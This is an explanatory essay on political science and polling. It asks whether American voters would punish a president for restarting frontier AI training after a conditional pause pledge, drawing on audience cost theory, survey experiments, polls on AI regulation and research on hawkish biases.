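# Whether voters would punish a leader for resuming AI development after a pause

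## What a pause pledge and an audience cost are

A pause pledge is a leader's public promise to halt some defined kind of AI development, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home for breaking a public commitment, beyond any support lost because people dislike the policy itself. Political scientists developed the idea to explain military crises, in which governments need others to believe their threats. It applies to AI because a government that has stopped the training of large models can restart it, and other governments have to guess whether it will.

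Suppose that a US president halts all training of frontier AI, the most capable models that companies know how to build, and promises to keep the halt for as long as China does the same. This is a conditional pledge, meaning one that holds only while a named rival also holds back. Eighteen months later, American intelligence agencies accuse a Chinese laboratory of secretly training a large model. China denies it, and the agencies will not publish their evidence. The president tells American companies to restart. This is a resumption, which means any return to the halted work, whether or not the pledge allowed it. American voters could punish the president for it, not care, or reward the president for refusing to fall behind. Their likely reaction matters from the day the president announces the pledge, because it affects how much the promise is worth.

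### How a public promise can tie a leader's hands

The standard theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which rises as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who cares little about the dispute will therefore back down early, while the cost is low, so staying in shows that the issue matters to the leader. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and observable military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions to other states more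 clearly than authoritarian governments can.

*Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, cites two explanations for why voters would mind a leader breaking a commitment. Fearon attributed their displeasure to the "international loss of credibility, face, or honor". Guisinger and Smith later argued that voters want their country to have a reputation for honesty because it needs one in negotiations.

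Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways of making a commitment believable: tying hands and sinking costs. According to the definitions quoted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a tied-hands signal raises the cost of backing down if a challenge comes but otherwise costs nothing. A sunk-cost signal is expensive from the start and doesn't change the later choice between fighting and giving way. A president who swears on television to keep AI training halted is tying hands. One who pays companies for their idle data centres is sinking costs, since the money is gone whether or not training restarts. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war, and they never bluff. Real leaders sometimes do bluff, which Fearon left as a puzzle.

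For a pause, the argument comes down to one inequality. Let *G* be what the leader expects to gain by resuming, such as a lead over the rival or faster economic growth, and let *L* be the political loss from breaking the pledge. The pledge holds only if

*L* > *G*

We can compare the two by measuring both in points of approval, so that *G* is the number of points the leader would give up to get the gain. A president who cannot run again may care less about approval and so give up more points for the same gain. *G* can also change over time. It grows if the rival seems to be catching up, so a pledge that held in its second month can fail in its twentieth even if voters' attitudes haven't changed.

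The rival must also decide whether to hold back. Suppose China's leaders gain *b* from a pause that both countries keep, and lose *d* if they hold back while the United States restarts, both measured against not pausing at all. If they think the chance of an American restart is *q*, holding back is better than not pausing only when (1 − *q*)*b* > *qd*, which means *q* < *b*/(*b* + *d*). If the loss from being left behind is four times the gain from a shared pause, *q* has to be below one in five. An audience cost in the United States lowers *q* only if China's leaders know about it and believe it is real.

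### The policy effect and the inconsistency penalty

When a president resumes AI development, approval can change for two reasons. The policy effect is the change that comes from people liking or disliking what the president does, whatever the president promised. The inconsistency penalty is the change that comes from the president having said one thing and done another. Audience cost theory is about the inconsistency penalty, but an opinion poll taken after the decision shows only the sum of the two.

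In a hypothetical example, a president with 40% approval halts training quietly and promises nothing. Approval rises to 52% when the president restarts training, so the policy effect is +12 points. A second president, also at 40%, makes a solemn public promise before halting, then restarts and ends up at 45%. The 7-point difference between the two presidents is the inconsistency penalty. Voters punished the second president for breaking the promise, but that president's approval still rose by 5 points.

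With the same penalty and a public that likes the policy less, the result changes:

| Invented public | Policy effect | Inconsistency penalty | Net change on resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen to restart | +12 | −7 | +5 |
| Mildly in favour | +3 | −7 | −4 |
| Opposed | −6 | −7 | −13 |

*P* is the policy effect, which is positive when voters like the restart, and *I* is the size of the penalty. The political loss is then *L* = *I* − *P*. The leader keeps the pledge only if this loss exceeds the strategic gain *G*, which means *I* > *G* + *P*. A leader who had promised nothing would restart whenever *G* + *P* was above zero, so the promise changes what the leader does only when *G* + *P* lies between zero and *I*. Below zero the leader would not restart anyway, and above *I* the leader would restart despite the promise. With the mildly favourable public in the table, the president keeps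 the pledge as long as the strategic gain is worth less to them than 4 points of approval.

A poll that finds majority support for restarting AI development shows the direction of the policy effect, but it doesn't measure the size of the penalty for breaking the pledge. Evidence that people dislike promise-breakers bears on that penalty but not on whether voters want the restart. Forecasting how voters would respond to a president who resumed development requires both kinds of evidence.

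### Three ways a pause can end

Whether voters see any inconsistency depends on how the pause ends. The agreed conditions for ending it may have been met, the rival may have broken it, or the leader may withdraw without either of these happening.

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) gives the fullest treatment of how a pause could end under agreed conditions. Finke imagines the NATO states and China agreeing to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so reputation is the main reason to comply. A "relaxation condition" is a test for raising the cap, and a "termination condition" is a test for ending the agreement. Finke reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for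 ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke's own proposal runs for five years. During that time, a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing the restrictions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society. If the parties cannot agree on these conditions by the end of the term, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

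A president who restarts training under terms like these has kept the promise, so in principle only the policy effect remains, but voters have to be able to tell that the terms were met. Finke grades possible conditions on accuracy (whether they track the real danger), verifiability and other criteria, and these two tend to trade off. A fixed end date scores high on verifiability but low on accuracy, because the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. Voters can easily check that a president waited until the promised date, but if the restart depends on a panel of experts deciding that the risk has fallen far enough, the opposition could dispute the panel's judgment.

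The case of the president and the secret Chinese laboratory involves a breach by the rival. If the pledge was conditional and the breach is real, resuming is consistent with the pledge. If the president promised an unconditional halt, resuming breaks the promise, however good the reason. The original wording and proof of the breach therefore matter a great deal, and the public may know little about either. Finke's agreement similarly lets a country withdraw on four months' notice after "extraordinary events", mainly meaning that a country outside the agreement is getting enough chips to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so the members could still stay ahead. Other countries may still not accept a withdrawal under such a clause as honest. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still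 do not recognise the withdrawal.

A leader may also simply leave the pause when the conditions for resuming have not been met and the rival has kept to the agreement. This leader wants the growth or the military advantage, or no longer believes in the danger. If there is an inconsistency penalty, it should be largest in this case.

American voters would have the most useful effect on Beijing if they punished a president for abandoning a working pause but not for resuming development in response to real cheating. Beijing would then have less reason to fear that its restraint will be exploited, and more reason not to cheat. If voters punished every restart alike, Beijing would still be reassured, but the threat of a restart would be less effective at deterring it from cheating.

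### Why the historical record misleads, and what Tomz did instead

Studying leaders who broke their word tends to understate audience costs, because leaders choose which promises to make and which to break. Suppose ten leaders are each considering a pause pledge. Six of them would lose 15 points of approval for breaking it, and four would lose 2. The six know their voters, so they either make no pledge or keep the one they make, and only the other four ever break one. A historian who studies the broken pledges would find an average loss of 2 points, although the average across all ten leaders is 9.8. Leaders also tend to break promises when events give them a good excuse, which would make the observed losses smaller still.

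Political scientists call this a selection effect, and it slowed research on audience costs for years. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) describes the pessimistic view that prevailed after two decades of research. On that view, if audience costs were large enough to observe, leaders would anticipate them and never back down, so nobody could measure them. Some researchers called these costs the "dark matter" of the discipline. The article addresses the problem by modeling repeated crises in which leaders anticipate audience costs, with a separate cost for each country.

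Michael Tomz, a political scientist, used a different method in 2007, a survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compares their answers. Levy and colleagues, who reused the design, describe how it works. Everyone reads that one country has invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to send troops if the attack continues, but sends none when it does. The United States stays out in both versions, so the difference in approval between the groups measures how much support the president loses by making an empty threat. Because chance decides who reads about a threat, the leader's foresight cannot distort the comparison. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, and the interests at stake, to make sure that no single detail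 of the story produced the result.

Respondents reacted very unfavourably to the president who did not follow through. When asked why they disapproved, 72% cited the president's inconsistency, "saying one thing and doing another". Excluding those who thought the president was incompetent for misreading the situation lowers the share to 61%.

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that a gap of this kind arises both because some people punish the leader for inconsistency and because some punish the leader for threatening force in the first place. A pause pledge raises the same difficulty, since voters may like or dislike a president for halting AI training at all, whether or not the president later breaks the pledge.

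A larger obstacle to applying Tomz's result to AI is that his president backed out, threatening to act and then not acting. A leader who resumes AI development backs in, promising not to act and then acting, and Levy and colleagues found a smaller penalty for that. Most of Tomz's respondents who gave reasons worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority mentioned honesty itself. A president who restarts AI training to keep up with China may look dishonest but hardly looks weak. If concern about resolve drives most of the punishment, voters could punish a leader much less for resuming.

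### Where matters stood in December 2026

So far the people asking for a slowdown have mostly worked at AI companies. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development. The heads of the companies followed on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the most detailed plan. He committed his company to giving outside evaluators access to its internal work and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him and that Elon Musk agreed too.

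ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a "speed limit" agreed between the United States and China rather than a halt, and that Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. None of these men answers to voters, so their commitments carry no audience cost of the kind Fearon described.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Forlini (2026), in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, noted that on the same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering".

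The two governments have since made smaller agreements. At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In the United States, the White House and several leading companies had issued a joint commitment on frontier AI in October. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary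 step towards self-regulation.

No government appears to have made a pause pledge by early December 2026. In a written question answered on 3 December, the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether British ministers had spoken to the US government about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister, Chris Elmore, replied that Britain talks regularly with the United States about AI and that the prime minister wants international agreement on four "guardrails", but he did not commit Britain to halting anything.

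## The view that voters would punish resumption

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. If they still thought so during a pause, a president who restarted development would lose support both for breaking a promise and for adopting a policy that voters dislike. Abandoning the pledge would therefore hurt the president politically even if the penalty for inconsistency, which researchers have measured only in other settings, were small.

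The main evidence for this view comes from polls on the pace of AI and on pausing it. These polls show what voters want when they are not asked to choose between safety and staying ahead of China.

### The demand for a slower pace

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Of these, 64% said it was too fast and 8% too slow (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% said it was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Neither AP nor NORC campaigns on AI. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so the result doesn't depend on who volunteers for online surveys.

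Earlier polls had similar results. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly", with 16% unsure. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, got 57% and 2% from 6,594 people in March. In a poll of registered voters reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Fox News is conservative and Pew is nonpartisan, so the sponsors' politics probably don't explain the similar results. Concern also seems to have grown since 2023, when *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that 49% of US respondents thought AI development was too fast.

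AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Because a president can lose only existing supporters, a Democratic president who restarted development would be taking a bigger risk than a Republican one. A Republican would still be acting against the stated view of just over half of his or her party.

People can say that AI is moving too fast without saying what they want done about it. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll worked with the university's engineering and business schools to ask people which of four options American AI companies should take. Of those polled, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac interviewed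 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

The poll that comes closest to measuring votes is a separate Quinnipiac survey of registered voters, published on 29 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This result doesn't show how strong that preference is, and many of these voters may still vote on other issues.

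To punish a president at the ballot box, voters also need an opponent they trust more on the issue. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 42% thought the Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% the Republicans. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, also from September, found a significant Democratic advantage too. AP-NORC found almost none, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Part of the difference between the polls may come from the question format, since Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. If many voters trust neither party, they could be annoyed with the president over an unpopular restart but have nobody to switch to.

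### Support for a pause

Polls that ask about a pause directly also find large majorities. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a "temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks". The pause would last until the country had stronger regulations. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour and 16% against. Verasight paid for the poll itself and has a commercial interest in attention for its surveys, but no obvious stake in AI policy. The question leaned slightly towards a pause, because the wording attributed the idea to "some experts" and included no argument against it. About 36% of respondents were strongly in favour, so nearly half of the supporters favoured a pause less strongly.

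The Future of Life Institute has a much clearer interest, because it led the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on the most powerful models. It surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). That is slightly below Verasight's figure, so the institute's interest probably didn't inflate the result by much.

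In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. In the newest poll on a pause, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% were in favour and 25% against, with 63% of Republicans in favour. The question combined the ban with the pause, so some supporters may have cared mainly about the ban.

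Taken at face value, these results suggest that a president who wanted to resume AI development would face resistance from voters. About two-thirds of voters, and nearly as large a share of Republicans, would have supported the pause when it began. The president would also be breaking a promise to keep the pause in place.

### Who expects politicians to pay

Campaigners present such numbers as a warning to politicians. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, cited January 2026 polls of battleground states and districts to argue that voters across the political spectrum "want lawmakers to act". The Future of Life Institute called its own results "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". Both were criticising leaders who do too little to control AI. Neither discussed a leader who resumes development after a pause, although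 the same reasoning would apply to that leader too.

Some politicians have acted as though the campaigners are right. Claims Journal reported before the November midterms that many candidates from both parties were running against AI expansion. William Lawrence, who wants a pause on AI models and data-centre construction, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August. Common Dreams attributes his win partly to local fears about data centres.

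Politicians with presidential ambitions have been more careful. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (August 2026), Axios asked likely Democratic candidates about Sanders's call to halt AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres but declined to comment on halting AI itself. Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on data-centre construction in three states. Both are on the left of the party and had been competing to take the toughest line on data centres, so their caution about AI development suggests they didn't see backing a pause as a safe way to win votes. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace, which may have made a pause easier to support.

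President Trump's ratings are a rough test of the campaigners' claim, because he has openly opposed slowing AI down. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how he was handling AI, close to the 34% who approved of him overall in Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters the same month. Most of the people who disapprove of him on AI probably disapprove of him in general, and the two polls give little sign that AI has lost him much more support. He has also never promised a pause, so his ratings can't show how much voters would punish a leader for breaking such a promise.

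### Restarting with rules and without

The most serious objection to this view is that support for a pause depends on what voters are offered instead. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public in order to inform policymakers, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The results are in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording. There were three options:

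- **No regulation.** Users would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI, and developers would face no additional rules.
- **Mandatory standards.** Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and loss of human control.
- **A temporary ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until research had proved them safe.

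Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. As a group, then, voters ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. The institute reads support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

For many voters, support for the ban depended on the alternative. Of the 63% of likely voters who chose it over no regulation, at most a third (21% of likely voters) can also have chosen it over standards. At least 42% of likely voters therefore chose a ban over no regulation but not over standards. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 47% among Democrats and 38% among Republicans.

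Other polls follow the same pattern. Support for stopping is high when the alternative is to oppose a pause or to have no rules, and much lower when people can choose something in between:

| Poll | Alternative to a pause | What would end the pause | Share choosing the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Opposing the bill | Safety rules from a federal regulator | 68% |
| Verasight, 2025 | Opposing the pause | Stronger regulations | 67% |
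| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No regulation | Research proving new systems safe | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Slowing down, among other options | A way to evaluate safety | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory standards | Research proving new systems safe | 21% |

The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so the exact gaps mean little. But the AI Policy Institute described the ban the same way to the same respondents both times, and support still fell by two-thirds. Similarly, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded from its own September 2026 poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

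For a president ending a pause, the temporary ban is roughly the existing policy, and the other two options are ways of restarting. Voters prefer mandatory standards to the ban by 45 points, but prefer the ban to no regulation by 46. These gaps measure preferences between policies, not changes in a president's approval, so they can't be put directly into the formula for the political loss. They suggest, however, that the policy effect would be positive for a restart under strict rules and negative for a restart without them.

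Someone who says AI is moving too fast might still welcome a restart. Suppose the pace before the pause was 10, a complete halt is 0, and voters dislike a pace more the further it is from the one they want, in either direction. A voter who wants a pace of *x* prefers restarting at a pace of *r* to a continued halt whenever *r* < 2*x*. Someone who wants a pace of 4 would accept a restart at 7 but would rather keep the halt than return to 10. Someone who wants a pace of 6 would accept a return to 10, despite having told a pollster that 10 was too fast. People answering today's polls compare the pace they want with that of a fast-moving industry, but during a pause they would compare it with no progress at all.

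The last rows of the table are not conclusive, because the wording favoured standards. The description of standards mentioned protection against bioweapons and loss of control, which many voters would also want from a ban, and it implied that companies could provide that protection. Voters who doubted that they could do so might have chosen differently. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. A restart under safety rules might not meet that condition if companies were training such systems before anyone knew how to control them.

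The rules would probably also have to be compulsory. Likely voters preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In late September 2026, Trump agreed on voluntary safety measures with technology executives, including outside assessments of their models. A president who restarted development on those terms would offer less than most voters want. The AI Policy Institute did not ask whether voters would prefer a continued ban to voluntary measures, so it is unclear whether they would oppose such a restart or just like it less than one with compulsory rules.

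The institute's results on data centres are less favourable to a president who wants to restart AI development. Voters preferred a local ban to data centres without AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the data centres came with safety rules and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% accepted the data centres. Opinion shifted in the same direction as it did for AI models, but the ban kept far more of its support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. If restarting AI development meant a burst of new construction, good safety rules might not make the restart popular.

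### What the promise said about ending

All of the pauses in the table have an end condition, and in practice most supporters were endorsing a delay. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 40% of respondents wanted development of AI that matches human experts to stop until it was safe and controllable, while only 17% wanted such AI never to be developed. The poll also found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause, so at least 37% gave both answers. The two are compatible if people want a pause first and regulated development afterwards.

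The proposed pauses would end under different conditions, though. Verasight's pause lasts until stronger regulations are in place. The Sanders–Casar bill's pause similarly ends when a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A president who had promised this kind of pause could restart development once the rules were in place without breaking the promise. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute asked about pauses that last until AI is proven safe, which legislation alone cannot achieve. A president who had promised that kind of pause would break the promise by restarting as soon as the rules passed, although many voters might like the new policy.

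Voters would therefore have the strongest reasons to punish a president who promised to wait for rules and then restarted without any, because that president would be breaking a promise and choosing the option voters like least. If the president instead restarted under strict rules but before meeting a promised safety test, voters would dislike the broken promise but favor the rules, and the result would depend on the size of the inconsistency penalty. A president who cares about approval would have good reason to write the rules first, so the threat of punishment would affect how development restarts more than whether it does.

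Suppose the American pledge was conditional and China had kept its side. American voters might be satisfied if the president restarted training with compulsory safety tests and protections against bioweapons. China would still fall behind, because American companies would be building more powerful models while Chinese companies were not. A restart with these safeguards could therefore harm China nearly as much as an unregulated one, even if it carried the least political risk for the president.

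## The view that voters would accept or reward resumption blamed on a rival

Restarting AI training looks easier to defend if the president can say that China has cheated. The president can then tell voters that the United States kept its word and will not let a rival exploit its restraint. A president who continues the pause has to explain why American laboratories are idle while a Chinese one trains a larger model, and will look naive if the accusation later proves true. Voters may never find out if the accusation was false, because the evidence is secret.

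On this view, a restart blamed on China would do the president little political harm and might raise approval. Blaming China could reduce the political loss, *L* = *I* − *P*, in two ways. The inconsistency penalty, *I*, may shrink if voters accept that China broke the deal first, which experiments on excuses can test. The policy effect, *P*, may rise because voters want to keep up with China or because they admire a president who stands up to it. The research behind this claim covers how people judge an adversary, what they think toughness shows about a leader, and which leaders they trust to make concessions.

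### How people judge an adversary

In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed known errors of judgement and noticed that almost all favour hawkish choices in a conflict. They call a choice hawkish if it shows suspicion or aggression towards an adversary, or a reluctance to trust one when a settlement is possible. These errors tend to make a leader who listens to a hawk and a dove find the hawk more persuasive than the arguments deserve. The essay is about leaders and advisers, but the errors are general features of human judgement, so voters probably make them too. The right-hand column of the table applies each error to a dispute over an AI pause.

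| Bias | What people tend to do | Possible effect during a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Overrate their own abilities and control | Americans expect to win a renewed race |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explain a rival's bad behaviour by its character | One suspicious data centre shows that China never meant to comply |
| Illusion of transparency | Assume that others can see their motives | Washington thinks its permitted research looks harmless |
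| Loss aversion | Mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain | American concessions feel larger than matching Chinese ones |
| Risk seeking in losses | Gamble to avoid a certain loss | A dangerous race seems better than surely falling behind |
| Pseudo-certainty | Forget that a scenario may never begin | Voters plan for Chinese cheating as if it were a fact |
| Reactive devaluation | Think less of an offer because a rival made it | A Chinese offer of inspections looks like a trick |

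The best-studied of these is the fundamental attribution error. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers believed. Their guesses followed the essay's position even when they knew the writer had no choice of side. Observers attribute bad behaviour by people they dislike to character, and good behaviour to circumstances. Interviews found the same pattern in how political activists in five Middle Eastern countries explained their enemies' actions.

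If inspectors find an unexplained computing cluster in China, a company may have built it without telling Beijing, or the army may be using it for work that the pause allows. Voters who make the attribution error will still conclude that China planned to cheat from the start. If the inspectors find nothing, the same voters can decide that China is complying only because it is short of chips. Either conclusion makes it easier for a president to argue for restarting development.

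Pseudo-certainty comes from the way people handle two-stage decisions. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a game in which players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Before starting, players had to choose between a sure $30 at that stage and an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the sure $30. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the same odds in a single step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 58% chose the chance of $45. The overall chance of getting the $30 was 25% in both versions, but in the two-stage game people ignored the 75% chance of never reaching the second stage.

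Kahneman and Renshon think Israeli hawks made this mistake about the Sinai Peninsula in the 1970s. The hawks stressed how useful the territory would be in another war with Egypt and neglected the possibility that giving it back would make such a war less likely.

In a pause, the first stage is whether China is cheating at all. Suppose staying paused does 100 units of harm if China is cheating and none if it isn't, while restarting a dangerous race does 40 units either way. Restarting then does less harm only if the chance that China is cheating is above 40%. A voter who thinks only about what happens if China is cheating compares 100 with 40, and wants to restart even if that chance is 10%.

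A voter who thinks only about what happens if AI escapes human control will want to keep the pause, whatever a Chinese laboratory is doing. Pseudo-certainty therefore leads voters to favour whichever policy guards against the catastrophe they have in mind, and a president who blames China has to keep them focused on the danger from China.

Kahneman and Renshon first published their argument in a magazine article in 2007, and it drew objections at once. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), the journalist Matthew Continetti replied that doves make the same errors just as often, because they take an enemy's docility at face value as readily as hawks take hostility. Kahneman and Renshon concede that suspicion is sometimes right, and that more politicians in the 1930s should have blamed Hitler's behaviour on his character. They also say they have found no deep reason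 why the errors should favour hawkish views, and they don't think psychology can confidently predict what a national leader will do.

A president's advisers might not catch such errors before anyone accuses China in public. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on how these biases, including reactive devaluation and risk seeking in losses, work in groups. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. This matters most for the decision to accuse China, which a small group would make in private. If that group overrated weak evidence of cheating, voters would hear the accusation from people who believe it.

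These biases would help any president, hawkish or dovish, defend a restart. But they would make it harder for a dovish president to keep the pause going after an accusation, because the case for patience depends on probabilities and on charitable readings of Chinese behaviour.

### Toughness as a sign of strong leadership

Some voters may want the pause to continue and still admire the president who ends it. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman calls this kind of conflict an issue-image trade-off. Friedman (2022) argues in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy* that voters cannot know which crises a president will face, so they look for signs of character. They treat hawkish positions as evidence of strength, by which he means a disposition to promote the national interest vigorously and not to back down from an adversary's challenge.

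In his main experiment, 1,000 Americans rated invented presidential candidates, each with five foreign policy positions drawn at random from 52 positions on 26 issues. Respondents rated the candidate's strength on a four-point scale and separately said how much they agreed with the positions. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher on strength than those with five dovish ones, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Respondents agreed with the two kinds of candidate about equally. The hawkish option raised perceived strength on all 26 issues. For example, candidates who would have kept troops in Afghanistan scored 0.20 points higher on strength, although respondents if anything preferred withdrawal.

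Each extra hawkish position had a modest effect, adding about 0.08 points, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. A restart would get far more attention than one line in a candidate's profile, so its effect could be larger, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

Friedman also used election surveys from 1980 to 2008, with 8,480 respondents, to see whether the pattern affected votes. When voters thought one candidate would spend more on defence, they rated that candidate 0.34 points higher on leadership on average. They were also more likely to vote for the candidate who seemed more hawkish, even after Friedman allowed for party, ideology and what voters themselves wanted to spend. He estimates that perceived strength accounts for 49% of this advantage, though the margin of error is very wide. Party loyalty had a much stronger influence on how voters rated a candidate's leadership.

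In 1960 John F. Kennedy promised to build up the armed forces, although only 22% of voters thought the country spent too little on defence. His advisers worried that Richard Nixon looked tougher on communism. One of them, Ithiel de Sola Pool, wrote that positions on issues "will not directly affect many votes" and that Kennedy should use them to show knowledge and competence. Friedman calls the strategy very successful in *How The "Commander-in-Chief Test" Distorts the Politics of U.S. Foreign Policy*, published in The National Interest. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, and nobody can say how many votes the promise brought him.

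If Friedman is right, a poll that asks whether people want AI development to restart will underestimate the policy effect. The poll measures only what voters think of the restart on its merits, while *P* also includes how the restart changes their opinion of the president. In the earlier example of a public opposed to the restart, the president lost 13 points. If the restart also makes the president look strong, and that is worth 8 points, *P* rises from −6 to +2 and the loss falls to 5.

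In Friedman's experiment, adding a hawkish position helped a candidate about as much regardless of the rest of the platform. A hawk and a dove should therefore gain similar amounts from restarting AI development. The dove may need the gain more, as Kennedy did, because opponents are more likely to call a dove weak.

Either president might get much of the benefit without resuming development. Friedman (2023), in *The Politics of Looking Strong*, finds that Americans like tough talk more than tough action. If that applies to AI, a president could denounce China's cheating, keep the pause and still look strong.

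### Who can afford to trust a rival

Halting AI development on condition that China does the same is a conciliatory act, and some leaders can make such gestures with less political risk than others. Nixon's record as an anti-communist, for example, protected him at home when he went to China in 1972. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) gives the usual explanation. Leaders know more than voters about the state of the world. When a dove proposes cooperation, voters cannot tell whether conditions favor it or whether the dove would have proposed it anyway. Hawks dislike cooperation, so a hawk who proposes it probably has a good reason.

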